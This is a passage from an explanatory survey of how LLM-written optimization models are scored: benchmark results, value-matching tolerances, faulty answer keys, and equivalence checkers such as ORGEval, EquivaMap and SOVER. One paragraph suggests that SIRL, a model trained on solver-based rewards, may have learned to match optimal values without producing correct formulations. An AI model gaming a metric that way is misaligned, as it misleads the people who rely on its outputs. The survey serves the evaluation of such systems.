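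Other studies also find that the difficulty lies in the formulation. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that older test sets often contain only textbook-size problems, with fewer than 20 elements. When it made problems progressively more complex, writing the constraints was the main bottleneck. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) gave five language models realistic business projects, and all five were better at coding their own formulation consistently than at producing a correct one. *OptiVerse* is a collection of 1,000 problems that extends to areas such as game theory and optimal control. On its hard problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 struggled to exceed 27% accuracy, mainly because of errors in modeling logic.

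The RetailOpt-190 scores above are from February 2026. In June, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* still listed 31.1% as the best result on RetailOpt-190, compared with 97.3% on the much simpler NL4Opt problems. Newer language models may well do better on both.

### How much of the gap comes from the test itself

Lian and colleagues judge correctness by a value match, but the choice of tolerance matters little. With a tolerance of 1% instead of 0.01%, DeepSeek's direct score rises from one correct answer to seven (3.7%) and Claude's from 43 to 51 (26.8%). DeepSeek's gap is still 87 points, so nearly all of its feasible answers are off by more than a rounding error. For the discrete logistics family, the paper gives the tolerance as 1% in one place and 10% in another, while the page that distributes the problems, *RetailOpt 190* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), applies 1% to only two of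 the family's four structures. The family has only 20 problems, so this inconsistency can't change the overall conclusion.

A more serious possibility is that the problem text is ambiguous, so a language model could model it faithfully and still miss the reference value. The paper describes its prompts as containing no equations, but the core-family prompts on the distribution page contain five, with an instruction to implement them exactly as written. The prompts also omit the reference model's assumption that the retailer starts without any older stock. A careful modeler would probably assume the same, since the data list no opening stock.

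The prompts and the reference model also appear to differ in how goods are allocated to distribution centers. In the prompts, the retailer chooses a total order for each product, and each center receives a fixed share equal to its share of demand. In the reference model printed in the paper, each center can order any amount within the supplier's total capacity.

The two versions give the same optimum when storage is plentiful, but not when it is tight. Suppose two centers each face demand for 100 units, a unit costs 10, and a lost sale costs 50. One center has room for 100 units and the other for 10. If each must receive half of every order, the smaller center limits the total to 20 units, and the cost is 200 for goods plus 9,000 for lost sales. If each center orders freely, together they can take 110 units, and the cost is 1,100 for goods plus 4,500 for lost sales. A program that followed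 the text exactly would report 9,200, and the scoring would mark it wrong because the reference value is 5,600.

This could explain some of the zeros in the table. Storage is tight in three of the four resource-limit structures, including one that gives a single center 96% of the space, and in three of the four stress structures. If their prompts contain the same equation as the core problems, a program that includes it will miss the reference value wherever storage binds unevenly. But this can't explain all of the zeros, because Claude also failed on all five problems from the remaining resource-limit structure, which removes the storage limits and cuts production to 30%. Without storage limits, the five centers are scaled copies of one another, so the optimum is the same with or without a fixed split.

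The published scores show that at least 24 of the 90 percentage points in DeepSeek's gap cannot be due to unclear problem text. Claude reached the reference value on 43 problems with direct generation and on another 20 with the structured prompt, so the text of those 63 problems was clear enough for at least one language model. DeepSeek's direct answers were right on at most one of them. Only 17 of its 190 programs failed to return a feasible answer, so at least 45 of the other 62 answers were feasible but wrong. These make up about 24% of the 190 problems. The scores alone cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from modeling errors and how much from ambiguous text.

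### Smaller gaps on well-known combinatorial problems

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026) measures the gap separately, using a different scoring method. Its test set, CP-SynC-XL, contains 100 combinatorial problems, such as bus driver scheduling, vehicle routing and number puzzles. In 58 of them any solution that meets the constraints will do, and in 42 the solution must also be optimal. The language model writes one program per problem, and the researchers run each program on many sets of data, for a total of 4,577 across all the problems.

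In this evaluation, an answer counts as *provided* if the program returns output in the required format within 256 seconds. It counts as *correct* if a check confirms that the solution satisfies the real constraints and, for optimization problems, is as good as the known optimum. This check catches a solution that breaks a constraint but happens to have the right objective value, which comparing values alone would miss.

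The language models wrote their programs as search procedures in plain Python, as Python programs that call the OR-Tools solver, or as MiniZinc programs that use the same solver. MiniZinc is a language designed for stating constraints.

| Method and language model | Provided | Correct | Share of provided answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
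| Python, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Python with solver, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| Python with solver, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| Python with solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| MiniZinc, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |
| MiniZinc, GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| MiniZinc, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |

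With a solver, the gap is at most 10 points. When DeepSeek-V3.2's Python program called the solver and returned an answer, that answer was right 84% of the time on these problems, even though almost all of the model's feasible answers on the retail problems were wrong.

Several differences make these problems more forgiving. They come from public libraries of classic problems, which the language models probably saw in training, and each specifies its input and output formats. The language models also had up to four rounds to fix crashes, formatting mistakes and slow programs. In the satisfaction problems, a model with unnecessary constraints still passes if it finds any valid solution. Most of the missing answers were timeouts, so the share tends to exclude the hardest data sets. The 84% also measures answers rather than faithful models, because a program with a missing constraint can return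 a valid solution when that constraint doesn't affect the result.

When a program that used the solver returned a wrong answer, its model usually permitted something the real problem forbids. The researchers examined the 12 problems that produced the most errors of this kind with Python and OR-Tools, which accounted for 750 of 837 cases, and traced every one of those cases to a mistranslation of the text. In 38% of them, the language model had dropped one or two conditions from a long description. In 16%, it had applied the template of a familiar problem, for example by making a buyer visit every market when only some visits were needed. In 10%, it had misread codes in the data, such as a zero or negative number with a special meaning.

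The other 36% involved confusion over the output format. Some of these models may have been correct but reported their solutions in a form that the checker interpreted differently. As with the fixed shares in RetailOpt-190, an unclear specification can make the measured gap larger than real modeling errors alone would.

When the prompt also asked for an efficient program, the execution rate of DeepSeek's solver-based Python programs rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The language model sometimes added limits on the variables to speed up the search without establishing that the best solution lay within them.

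### Answers without a solver

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 200 fully specified problems from ten areas, such as production planning and staff scheduling, and asked for the decisions directly. A separate program then checked each plan against the real constraints and recalculated its cost or profit. "Feasible" therefore means something stronger here than it does in a solver's result, because a feasible plan would work in the situation described.

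Feasibility is hard to achieve by this standard. GPT-5.2-pro did best, with 65.0% of its plans feasible and 30.5% both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 49.0% and 21.5%. In crew assignment, where qualifications, coverage and workload limits interact closely, the six models produced only one feasible plan in 120 attempts.

The plans that met the constraints were usually good, with an average value between 89% and 96% of the optimum for each model. The difference between feasible and optimal was clearest in facility location, where 85% of the plans satisfied every constraint but none came within 0.1% of the lowest cost. A company that used one of those feasible plans would serve all its customers but pay more than necessary.

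## Matching a known optimal value

Most published accuracy figures for these systems give the share of generated programs that return the stored optimal value. Comparing values is a much better test than checking the solver's status, but some incorrect models pass and some correct ones fail.

### The score and its tolerance

Let z* be the stored value and z the value that the generated program prints. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, a project to train small language models for this task, count an answer as correct if the program runs, prints a value and satisfies

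```
|z − z*| / (|z*| + 1)  <  0.000001
```

A system's accuracy is the share of test problems on which this holds. Adding 1 to the denominator keeps the formula defined when the optimum is zero. For the milk shop, whose correct cost is 620, the printed value may be off by up to about 0.0006.

Other researchers choose different tolerances. Li and Hai accept a relative difference of one part in 10,000. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relative tolerance together with an absolute tolerance of 0.01. If a problem has no optimum, the answer key holds a status instead of a value. For example, when the label is "No Best Solution", Li and Hai require the generated model to be infeasible or unbounded.

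A good tolerance allows for rounding but still catches modeling errors. With 1,790 pounds of resin, the cup firm's best profit is $2,618.75 if it can sell part of a case and $2,615 if it cannot. A program that rounds the first figure to 2,618.8 fails at a tolerance of one part in a million but passes at one part in 10,000. Both tolerances distinguish the two profits, which differ by 0.14%. Under the 1% tolerance that Lian and colleagues use for some of their retail problems, the two profits would count as equal.

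In the milk example, the solver's status exposed only one of the eight faulty models in the earlier table, the infeasible one. Comparing the result with 620 exposes seven, all but the model without purchase limits. The comparison also accepts equivalent forms without extra work. For example, a modeler who sees that milk cannot be stored may leave out the storage variable and minimize 2·x1 + 5·x2 with x1 at least 60 and x2 at least 100. That model has a different form from the reference but also returns 620.

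### How wrong models pass

Suppose the week 2 price of milk is 2.5 instead of 5. Buying a unit in week 1 and storing it costs 3, so storage no longer saves money. The optimal plan in the faithful model is to buy 60 units in week 1 and 100 in week 2, for a cost of 120 + 250 = 370. The model without the expiry rule gives the same plan and cost, so it would pass a test with these prices.

The two models give the same cost whenever the week 2 price is 3 or less. At exactly 3, both return 420, but the model without the expiry rule has several best plans. One of them buys 120 units in week 1, stores 60 and buys 40 in week 2. If the solver returns that plan, the value matches even though 60 units will spoil and the shop will run short.

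Likewise, a model missing any other constraint still gives the correct value when no plan that breaks the constraint is better than the best plan that follows it. A model with an unnecessary extra constraint gives the correct value when at least one of the best plans satisfies it. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an extra constraint, in which a carmaker has 80 labor-hours. A sedan earns $30 and takes one hour, and an SUV earns $50 and takes two. The paper reports an optimal value of $2,000 both for the correct model and for one that also caps production at 40 cars, but the correct model's optimum is actually $2,400, from 80 sedans. If an SUV earns $70 instead, the best plan in both models is 40 SUVs, which earn $2,800. If the labor limit then rises to 200 hours, the correct model's optimum becomes $7,000, while the capped model's stays at $2,800.

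Wu and colleagues, who were building a tool to repair faulty models, looked for such coincidences in real outputs. They had the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash attempt 801 problems from six test sets, and then read all 359 outputs whose values were correct. Four of them contained errors:

- In a packing problem, the model left out the requirement to use at least five large boxes. The best plan uses six anyway.
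- A furniture buyer who orders from supplier A must also buy at least 10 chairs from supplier B. The model required 10 orders, or 100 chairs. The best plan buys only from supplier C, so the rule never applies.
- In a network problem, bandwidth differs by direction, but the model gave both directions of each link the same figure. None of the altered links changes the best route.
- In an inventory problem, the model mixed up shortages and surpluses, so that unmet demand escaped its penalty. A plan that meets all demand without any penalty exists, so the correct optimum is zero, and the faulty model also reports zero.

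The first three errors would matter only with different data. The last is more worrying because the faulty model does not penalize shortages, so its plan may leave demand unmet even on the test data.

For some problems, matching the optimal value is no stronger evidence that a model is correct than a feasible status. Wang and colleagues describe a planner who only wants to know whether some set of facilities can serve every customer within a budget. The objective is the constant 0, so every feasible model has the optimal value 0. If facilities can serve part of a customer's demand, a model that requires only half of each customer's demand to be covered is wrong but still matches the correct value. If a facility must serve a customer either fully or not at all, requiring half is equivalent to requiring full coverage.

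A wrong model can also match a known result of infeasibility. In another of their examples, a carmaker has 10 labor-hours and must build at least 20 sedans, which is impossible. A wrong model that instead requires 5 sedans and 7 SUVs needs 19 hours, so it is infeasible too. The milk shop problem with a week's delivery time is also infeasible, and a model that wrongly applies one limit of 120 units to both weeks together would be infeasible for an unrelated reason.

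### How right models fail

Someone who writes the milk shop's costs in cents gets 62,000 instead of 620, and someone who maximizes the negative of the cost gets −620. Both find the right plan but fail the comparison unless the program converts the result before printing it. Li and Hai prove that multiplying an objective by a positive constant never changes the best decisions. When they doubled the objective in 326 correct models, the optimal value changed in about 95% of them, so checking for a matching value would have rejected nearly all of these correct variants.

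Disagreements about whole numbers are harder to resolve. Unless the cup firm is described as selling only full cases, a careful reader could defend either $2,618.75 or $2,615, but the answer key contains only one of them. Researchers don't agree on a default. Lian and colleagues treat language models' tendency to use continuous variables as a common failure, while one of the hints Zhang and colleagues give their models is to avoid whole-number requirements unless the problem explicitly calls for them.

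Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how often a correct model fails to match the stored value. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed that value on 442 problems. The researchers checked 339 of these outputs against the problem text, without using the stored answers, and reached a verdict on 330. Nine of the 330 (2.7%) were faithful to the text, including a correct model of a supply problem that really is infeasible.

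For another nine outputs, the problem text was too unclear to settle the matter. One aircraft-scheduling problem, for instance, describes the target times as the earliest permitted landing times but also sets a penalty for landing before them.

The 2.7% probably understates how often faithful models fail, because the researchers chose the 339 outputs by screening for evidence of errors. The screening found little or no such evidence in the other 103. If all 103 were faithful, the share would be about 26%.

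The expert labels in *OptArgus* show no false rejections. For each of its 13 language models, the number of fully correct outputs equals the number of value matches minus the number of faulty matches, so no output that missed the value was counted as correct. Experts had validated the reference models for all 484 problems beforehand, which should have removed most bad answer keys. They may also have treated a wrong value as an error in itself.

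### How often a match hides an error

Five studies offer an estimate of how many matching outputs are nevertheless wrong.

| Study | Source of the outputs | Matching outputs | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own 20-billion-parameter model | 30 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 359 | 4 (1.1%) |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 3 (5.2%) |
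| Li and Hai | Qwen2.5-7B | 562 | At least 36 (6.4%) |
| *OptArgus* | 13 language models | 4,788 | 580 (12.1%) |

The sample of 30 is too small to show that such errors are rare. If 5% of matching outputs were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no wrong ones about a fifth of the time.

The third row comes from *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026). A robust optimization problem requires a plan that works for every value its uncertain numbers might take, such as the amount of batter a cake needs. The language model has to use some algebra to turn this into an ordinary linear program. Three experts judged the formulas before they looked at the code. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the known value on 58 of 64 problems, and the experts found structural errors in three of those 58.

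Chen and colleagues also tested AutoREM, which gives the same language model a memory of lessons drawn from earlier mistakes. It matched the known optimal value on 62 problems, and the experts accepted the formulas in all 62. In one case, though, the language model that wrote the code had introduced a structural error that did not affect the optimum, so the solver ran a wrong model. By value match, AutoREM solved four more problems than the plain model (62 against 58), but by the experts' judgment of the formulas, it solved seven more (63 against 56).

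Li and Hai found 36 outputs that matched the known optimal value but did not fit the problem text. There may be more, because they examined only the 155 matching outputs that their tests had flagged. One of the 36 stated an upper limit as a lower limit, and still matched because the optimum lay exactly on that limit. Some of the 36 may be harmless, since the count includes outputs with superfluous constraints.

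*OptArgus* reports the widest range of error rates among matches, from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model fine-tuned for optimization. The four fine-tuned models together had errors in 19.7% of their matches, compared with 8.5% for the nine general-purpose models.

A language model that is often wrong will tend to have more false matches, even if each of its mistakes is no harder to detect. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and m the share of wrong outputs that still match the value. If every correct output matches, the share of matches that are wrong is

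```
p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)
```

Li and Hai measured how often a wrong model still gives the correct optimal value. They took correct models for 326 NL4Opt problems and made 5,545 altered copies, each with one known error. Of these, 1,321 (23.8%) still gave the correct value. At that rate, if a system gets 10% of its models wrong, 2.6% of the models that match the known value are wrong. If it gets half of them wrong, the figure rises to 19%.

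The type of error makes a large difference to m:

| Inserted error | Mutants | Kept the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 326 | 1% |
| Inequality reversed | 849 | 5% |
| Limits of different constraints swapped | 693 | 12% |
| Term missing from the objective | 647 | 15% |
| Number attached to the wrong product or activity | 720 | 33% |
| Constant in place of a limit | 709 | 34% |
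| Constant in place of a coefficient | 755 | 36% |
| Constraint missing | 846 | 42% |

Missing constraints go undetected most often, because many constraints do not bind. Reversing an inequality usually either forbids the best plan or permits a much better one. The overall 23.8% depends on the mix of mutant types, which the researchers chose.

Real outputs give a similar average. *OptArgus* contains 2,084 faulty outputs, of which 580 (27.8%) matched the value. The average hides large differences between language models, however:

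| Language model | Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4b | 419 | 11 | 2.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 91 | 21 | 23.1% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 240 | 110 | 45.8% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 136 | 89 | 65.4% |

Most of Qwen3-4b's faults were implementation errors, and its faulty programs seldom produced the right number. SIRL, at the other extreme, had the highest rate of value matches of all 13 language models (90.3%) but only the seventh-highest rate of fully correct outputs (71.9%). Its developers trained it with rewards based on solver results, which may have taught it to produce the right value without always producing the right optimization model, though one language model isn't enough to establish that.

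The formula cannot explain why Wu and colleagues found so few false matches. DeepSeek V4 Flash got more than half of their problems wrong, which should have produced many false matches. They identified at least 325 unfaithful outputs, but only four (1.2%) matched the known optimal value.

The test problems may be part of the reason. Two of the six test sets, OptMATH and the complex part of MAMO, contain harder problems, in which a mistake is more likely to change the optimum. None of the four false matches came from these sets. The labels may also differ, because Wu and colleagues looked for substantive inconsistencies with the problem, while the *OptArgus* experts also recorded unnecessary variables and differences between the formulas and the code, some of which still give the solver a faithful model. The two papers share six authors, so different levels of reviewer expertise are an unlikely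 explanation. Applying both sets of rules to the same outputs would show how much the labeling matters.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the person who prepared the milk problem forgot the expiry rule and stored 500 as the answer. The faithful model returns 620 and fails the check, while the model that also omits the rule passes.

Errors in answer keys are common. A 2025 survey by Xiao and colleagues reports error rates of at least 26.4% for NL4Opt and at least 54% for IndustryOR, a collection of 100 industrial problems. Zhang and colleagues found that 50% of the IndustryOR problems, 51% of the complex MAMO problems and 41% of the OptMATH problems needed correction or clarification. Besides wrong answers, these figures include problems that lacked data, could not be solved as stated, or left open whether a variable had to be a whole number.

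Li and Hai used a narrower, mechanical check on NL4Opt, a test set that includes expert-written formulations and published optimal values. Li and Hai solved each formulation twice, once with continuous variables and once with integer variables, and compared the results with the published value. In 18 of 207 problems (8.7%), neither result matched. This check finds only contradictions between the formulation and the published value, so it misses any problem in which both contain the same mistake. That may be why the figure is much lower than the survey's.

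Zhang and colleagues had a team of operations research faculty and doctoral students review the three test sets four times over a month and correct both the problem texts and the answers. The accuracy of one unchanged language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 40–60% on the original sets to 70–90% on the corrected ones. Much of the language model's apparent weakness was therefore a problem with the tests. Some of the increase may also have come from clearer wording, which makes a problem easier to model as well as easier to score.

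The training data were too large to check by hand, so the team used a partly automatic method:

1. A language model looked for missing data in the 2,700 problems of OR-Instruct, the training set that accompanies IndustryOR. It found 180 incomplete problems and filled the gaps, and experts verified the new values.
2. Experts compared GPT-OSS-20B's answers with the stored ones, decided which side was wrong, and wrote short hints about the model's recurring mistakes. One hint gives the correct balance equation for a factory that can deliver late.
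3. A larger language model solved each problem 64 times with the relevant hints, and the most frequent value became the new answer.

The new answer differed from the old one in 602 of the 2,700 problems. With majority voting, a mistake that the language model makes most of the time becomes the official answer. The hints reduce this risk for mistakes that the experts had noticed.

Fine-tuning on the original data lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average score on the cleaned tests from 68.2% to 57.9%, while fine-tuning on the cleaned data instead raised it to 81.7%. The two training sets also differed in how the researchers produced the worked solutions, so bad answers were not necessarily the only cause of the drop.

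Even a cleaned answer key depends on conventions for interpreting the problems. In one MAMO problem, regions with spare medicines supply regions that need them, and shipping through a third region is sometimes cheaper than shipping directly. The experts' hint allows such detours unless the problem explicitly rules them out. A modeler who allows only direct shipments gets a higher cost and is marked wrong, although the description can probably be read that way too.

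### One number for one set of data

If the answer key is right, a matching value shows that the program found the correct optimal value for one set of data, but the plan may still be unusable. In the milk example with a week 2 price of 3, a plan that would leave the shop short still had the right value.

Checking the plan against the real constraints, as Tso and colleagues did in ConstraintBench, would rule out the plan that stores 60 units of milk. A plan that passes this check and has the known optimal cost is optimal for those data, whatever model produced it.

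The model could still be wrong. At a week 2 price of 2.5, the model without the expiry rule returns a plan that passes both checks. If the price rises to 5 and the shop runs the same program again, it gets the plan that has a calculated cost of 500 and leaves the shop 60 units short. Wang and colleagues, like Li and Hai, therefore require a correct model to work for all possible data.

Testing a model on several data sets makes a coincidental match less likely, but someone has to know the optimal value for each set. Finding those values usually requires a correct model of the problem, which a company using a language model to write one does not yet have. Published match rates indicate how often a system has succeeded on test problems, but they cannot show whether the model it generated for the company is correct.

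## Comparing the generated model with a reference model

Comparing optimal values tests a model on only one set of data. Researchers who have a reference model, written or checked by experts, can also compare the formulas and find differences that would matter only with other data. They first have to decide which differences count as errors, because two correct models of the same problem can be written quite differently.

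### When two models count as the same

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives two examples in which the optimal value does not reliably show whether a model is correct. In one, a workshop has 100 hours of machine time. A desk earns $50 and a bookshelf $30, each takes an hour, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is to make 100 desks, for a profit of $5,000. A model without the limit on bookshelves gives the same plan and profit, but it describes a different problem. If the profit on a bookshelf rises to $60, the correct model gives a plan of 70 bookshelves and 30 desks, for $5,700. The other model gives a plan of 100 bookshelves, which is 30 more than the workshop can sell.

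In the other example, a company needs at least 100 units of material. Supplier A charges $4 a unit and can deliver 60, while supplier B charges $6 and can deliver 70. The company should buy 60 units from A and 40 from B. The cost is 480 in a model that uses dollars and 48,000 in one that uses cents, but both models lead to the same order.

ORGEval, by Wang and colleagues, sets the strictest standard. It treats two models as equivalent only if renaming the variables and reordering the variables and constraints makes them identical, whatever the data. Under this rule, the model in cents is not equivalent to the model in dollars.

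A looser standard requires that the two models permit the same plans and rank them in the same order. The models in dollars and cents meet it, because a plan that costs less in dollars also costs less in cents. The two workshop models fail it, because only one permits 80 bookshelves.

The loosest standard requires only a quick way to convert any optimal solution of the generated model into an optimal solution of the reference. The conversion has to be quick because a slow one could solve the reference from scratch without using the generated model. *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019), a survey, calls a model that meets this standard an exact reformulation, as opposed to a relaxation, whose optimal value is only a bound on the original's. The milk model without the expiry rule is a relaxation, since its cost of 500 is only a lower bound on the true cost of 620.

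The two looser standards can give different results for a sensible model. The reference model for the milk shop requires purchases to cover *at least* the demand, but another modeler might require them to equal it. Only the reference model would then allow buying 70 units in week 1, so the sets of permitted plans differ. As long as milk has a positive price, though, buying more than customers want only adds cost, so both models have the same best plan.

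In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) argue against reducing the comparison to a single verdict. Their program reports separately whether two models agree on the feasible set, the ranking of plans, the optimal value and the set of best plans. Two models can agree on one of these and differ on another. For instance, a model that maximizes cost instead of minimizing it has the right feasible set but the wrong ranking.

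### ORGEval: comparing the models as graphs

ORGEval applies the strictest standard without solving either model. It works in four steps:

1. Fill both models with the same data.
2. Turn each model into a graph, with one node for every variable and one for every constraint. A variable's node records its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be an integer. A constraint's node records its limit and the direction of the inequality. A line joins a variable to each constraint in which it appears, and carries the coefficient.
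3. Run the Weisfeiler–Lehman test on both graphs. The test first gives nodes with the same recorded features the same color. It then recolors each node according to its own color, its neighbors' colors and the coefficients on the lines between them, and repeats this until no more nodes separate.
4. Count the nodes of each color. If the counts differ, the models differ.

In the cup firm's model, the two products have different profits and the two constraints have different limits, so all four nodes have different colors from the start. A model that reverses the resin inequality, or swaps the resin needs of mugs and glasses, produces colors that don't match the reference model's and fails the comparison.

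Different models can have equal counts. Suppose six corridors join six guard posts, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or both. The corridors need only three guards if they form a single ring, but they need four if they form two separate triangles. The test cannot distinguish these layouts because in both, every post touches two corridors and every corridor touches two posts, so it gives all the posts one color and all the corridors another.

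Wang and colleagues therefore prove that equal color counts mean the two models are identical, up to renaming and reordering, if both models meet a condition. The nodes that share a color with another node, if there are any, must split into groups so that every group has the same colors, each color appears only once in a group, and no line joins two groups. Two identical trucks, each with its own weight limit, satisfy the condition if the only link between them is a shared demand constraint. The guard posts do not, because corridors would link the groups however the nodes were split.

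The condition usually holds when the data are random. For example, if every guard post has its own randomly drawn wage, all the posts get different colors and the test can distinguish the ring from the triangles. All the reference models in Bench4Opt, the test set that accompanies ORGEval, meet the condition. If a generated model does not, ORGEval can safely reject it, because an identical copy of the reference would meet the condition.

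Comparing graphs is much faster than solving hard problems. On 25 large models that no solver had yet solved, ORGEval took 32 seconds on average. Its results are also more consistent when the data change. Wang and colleagues filled each pair of models with five random sets of data, and ORGEval gave the same result all five times for every pair. Comparing optimal values was impossible for more than 60% of the models, because random data made them infeasible, and the result varied for about 6% of the rest.

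Bench4Opt contains 394 problem descriptions, with the data in separate files. It appears from the published percentages to describe each of 197 problems twice, once in a structured form that lists the variables and constraints and once in a shorter form. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 had the highest accuracy in 2025, at 54.8%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.5% on the structured descriptions and 46.2% on the shorter ones.

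These scores may be too low because ORGEval also rejects many correct models. The cup firm's limit on hours can be written as B/15 + C/15 ≤ 8 or, after multiplying by 15, as B + C ≤ 120. Both inequalities permit the same plans, but their numbers differ, so the strict definition treats them as different. It also excludes slack variables, which measure the unused part of a limit. If r stands for leftover resin, the resin constraint becomes 20B + 12C + r = 1,800 with r ≥ 0, which permits the same cup plans as before. Wang and colleagues exclude such models deliberately because, in their view, an added variable departs from the meaning stated in the text. That rule is defensible for grading how closely a model follows a description, but it is too strict for a user who only wants correct decisions.

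Zhu and Xu tested a structural comparison like ORGEval's on 173 of the Bench4Opt problems, with two descriptions of each. It rejected 25 models from GPT-5.4, 8 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 from Qwen3.5 that provably had the same feasible set as the reference model. Some of these models may still have had a wrong objective, in which case rejecting them was correct.

The same study shows how many faulty models an execution rate fails to detect. Of the 334 GPT-5.4 models that the program could read, 49 provably differed from the reference in at least one respect, as did 35 of 156 for Claude and 25 of 196 for Qwen. The true numbers are probably higher, because the program could match up the variables in only about 83% of cases. However, a difference in optimal value alone can be harmless, for example when a model uses cents instead of dollars.

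### EquivaMap: translating a solution

Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025), in *EquivaMap*, use the loosest standard. Their method needs a language model to work out how the variables of the two models correspond:

1. The language model reads both sets of formulas, without the data, and a description of each variable. For every variable in the reference, it writes a linear expression in the variables of the generated model.
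2. A solver finds an optimal solution of the generated model for one set of data.
3. The program puts that solution into the expressions, which gives a plan in the reference model's variables.
4. The program checks whether this plan satisfies the reference constraints and reaches the reference model's optimal value.

Suppose a generated model for the cup firm counts production in pallets of five cases, with P pallets of mugs and Q of champagne glasses. The language model should write B = 5P and C = 5Q. The solver returns 9 and 15 pallets, which convert to 45 and 75 cases. In the reference model, this plan is feasible and earns $2,625. The check would also succeed if the generated model measured profit in cents, because the last step uses only the reference objective.

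Zhai and colleagues repeat the procedure three times and accept the model if any attempt succeeds. They tested it on pairs of models they made by altering existing ones, for example by adding slack variables or changing units. EquivaMap classified every pair correctly when GPT-4 wrote the expressions. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test rejected all 193 models that differed from the reference only by slack variables, and comparing optimal values failed on every pair with changed units.

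However, the wrong models in this test were easy to catch because each was either an unrelated problem or a copy that lacked a binding constraint. A missing constraint that does not bind is harder to catch. In the workshop without the bookshelf limit, the solver returns 100 desks. This plan is also feasible and optimal in the reference model, so EquivaMap accepts the wrong model. The language model's expressions apply to any data, but EquivaMap checks only one solution for one set of data.

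Two later studies found more errors. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal reran EquivaMap on 2,178 pairs from the same collection, and it judged 88.8% correctly. Most of the errors came from inaccurate or incomplete expressions, which make a correct model look wrong. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) tested EquivaMap on 54 new, harder pairs, using a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5, to write the expressions. EquivaMap rejected 5 of the 42 valid models, and all 5 needed a nonlinear expression that the method does not allow. It also accepted 5 of the 12 invalid models.

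Three of those five contained invalid cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that speeds up the search without excluding any permitted whole-number solution. An AI system called EvoCut had proposed one for the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It forbids loops of three cities that pass through the first city. When there are exactly three cities, such a loop is the complete round trip, so the constraint wrongly forbids it. A test on ten cities would not reveal the mistake, because a complete round trip through more than three cities cannot contain a three-city loop.

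### SOVER: searching for a counterexample

SOVER also asks a language model how the variables correspond, and extends the question to the data, such as costs and capacities. It then rewrites both models in the same variables and passes them to Z3, a logic solver that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of formulas. Z3 makes two searches. It first looks for a plan that one model permits and the other forbids. If there is none, it looks for two permitted plans that the models rank differently. If both searches prove that no such example exists, two conditions hold:

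```
for every plan x:              A permits x  ⇔  B permits x
for all permitted x and y:     costA(x) ≤ costA(y)  ⇔  costB(x) ≤ costB(y)
```

The two models therefore have the same best plans. If a plan is best in A, no plan that A permits ranks above it. By the first condition B permits the same plans, and by the second it ranks them in the same order, so the plan is also best in B. The same argument shows that every best plan in B is best in A.

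Z3 can return a plan of 80 bookshelves and no desks for the workshop, which breaks the bookshelf limit and points directly to the missing constraint. Z3 finds no counterexample for the models in dollars and cents, and SOVER accepts the pair.

Nonlinear models need a different solver. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal give the example of a facility that stores water in two cylindrical tanks. The decision variables are the tanks' volumes in one model and their radii in the other. A tank three meters high has volume 3πr², so replacing volume with radius turns a linear model into a nonlinear one. SOVER checks such pairs with dReal, a logic solver that works within a numerical tolerance. The tolerance makes the guarantee slightly weaker, so a best solution of one model is only guaranteed to be within a small margin of the best in the other.

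Bhattacharyya and Baranwal prepared 150 nonlinear pairs, of which 100 were equivalent and 50 differed subtly, such as by a changed coefficient or a reversed inequality. SOVER classified 149 correctly, including all 50 non-equivalent pairs. The one error was an equivalent pair that SOVER could not certify because the language model had given an incomplete mapping of the variables. They did not run any other method on the nonlinear pairs, so the result does not show how much SOVER improves on the alternatives. On the 2,178 linear and integer pairs, SOVER classified 99.8% correctly, compared with 88.8% for EquivaMap.

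The next table applies each method's rules to the milk shop, assuming the language model maps the variables correctly. "Same" means the method treats the altered model as equivalent to the reference.

| Change to the milk model | Faithful? | Value match | ORGEval | EquivaMap | SOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed, constraints reordered | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Costs in cents | Yes | Different | Different | Same | Same |
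| Slack variable added | Yes | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Purchases equal demand exactly | Yes | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Expiry rule missing, week 2 price 5 | No | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Expiry rule missing, week 2 price 2.5 | No | Same | Different | Same | Different |

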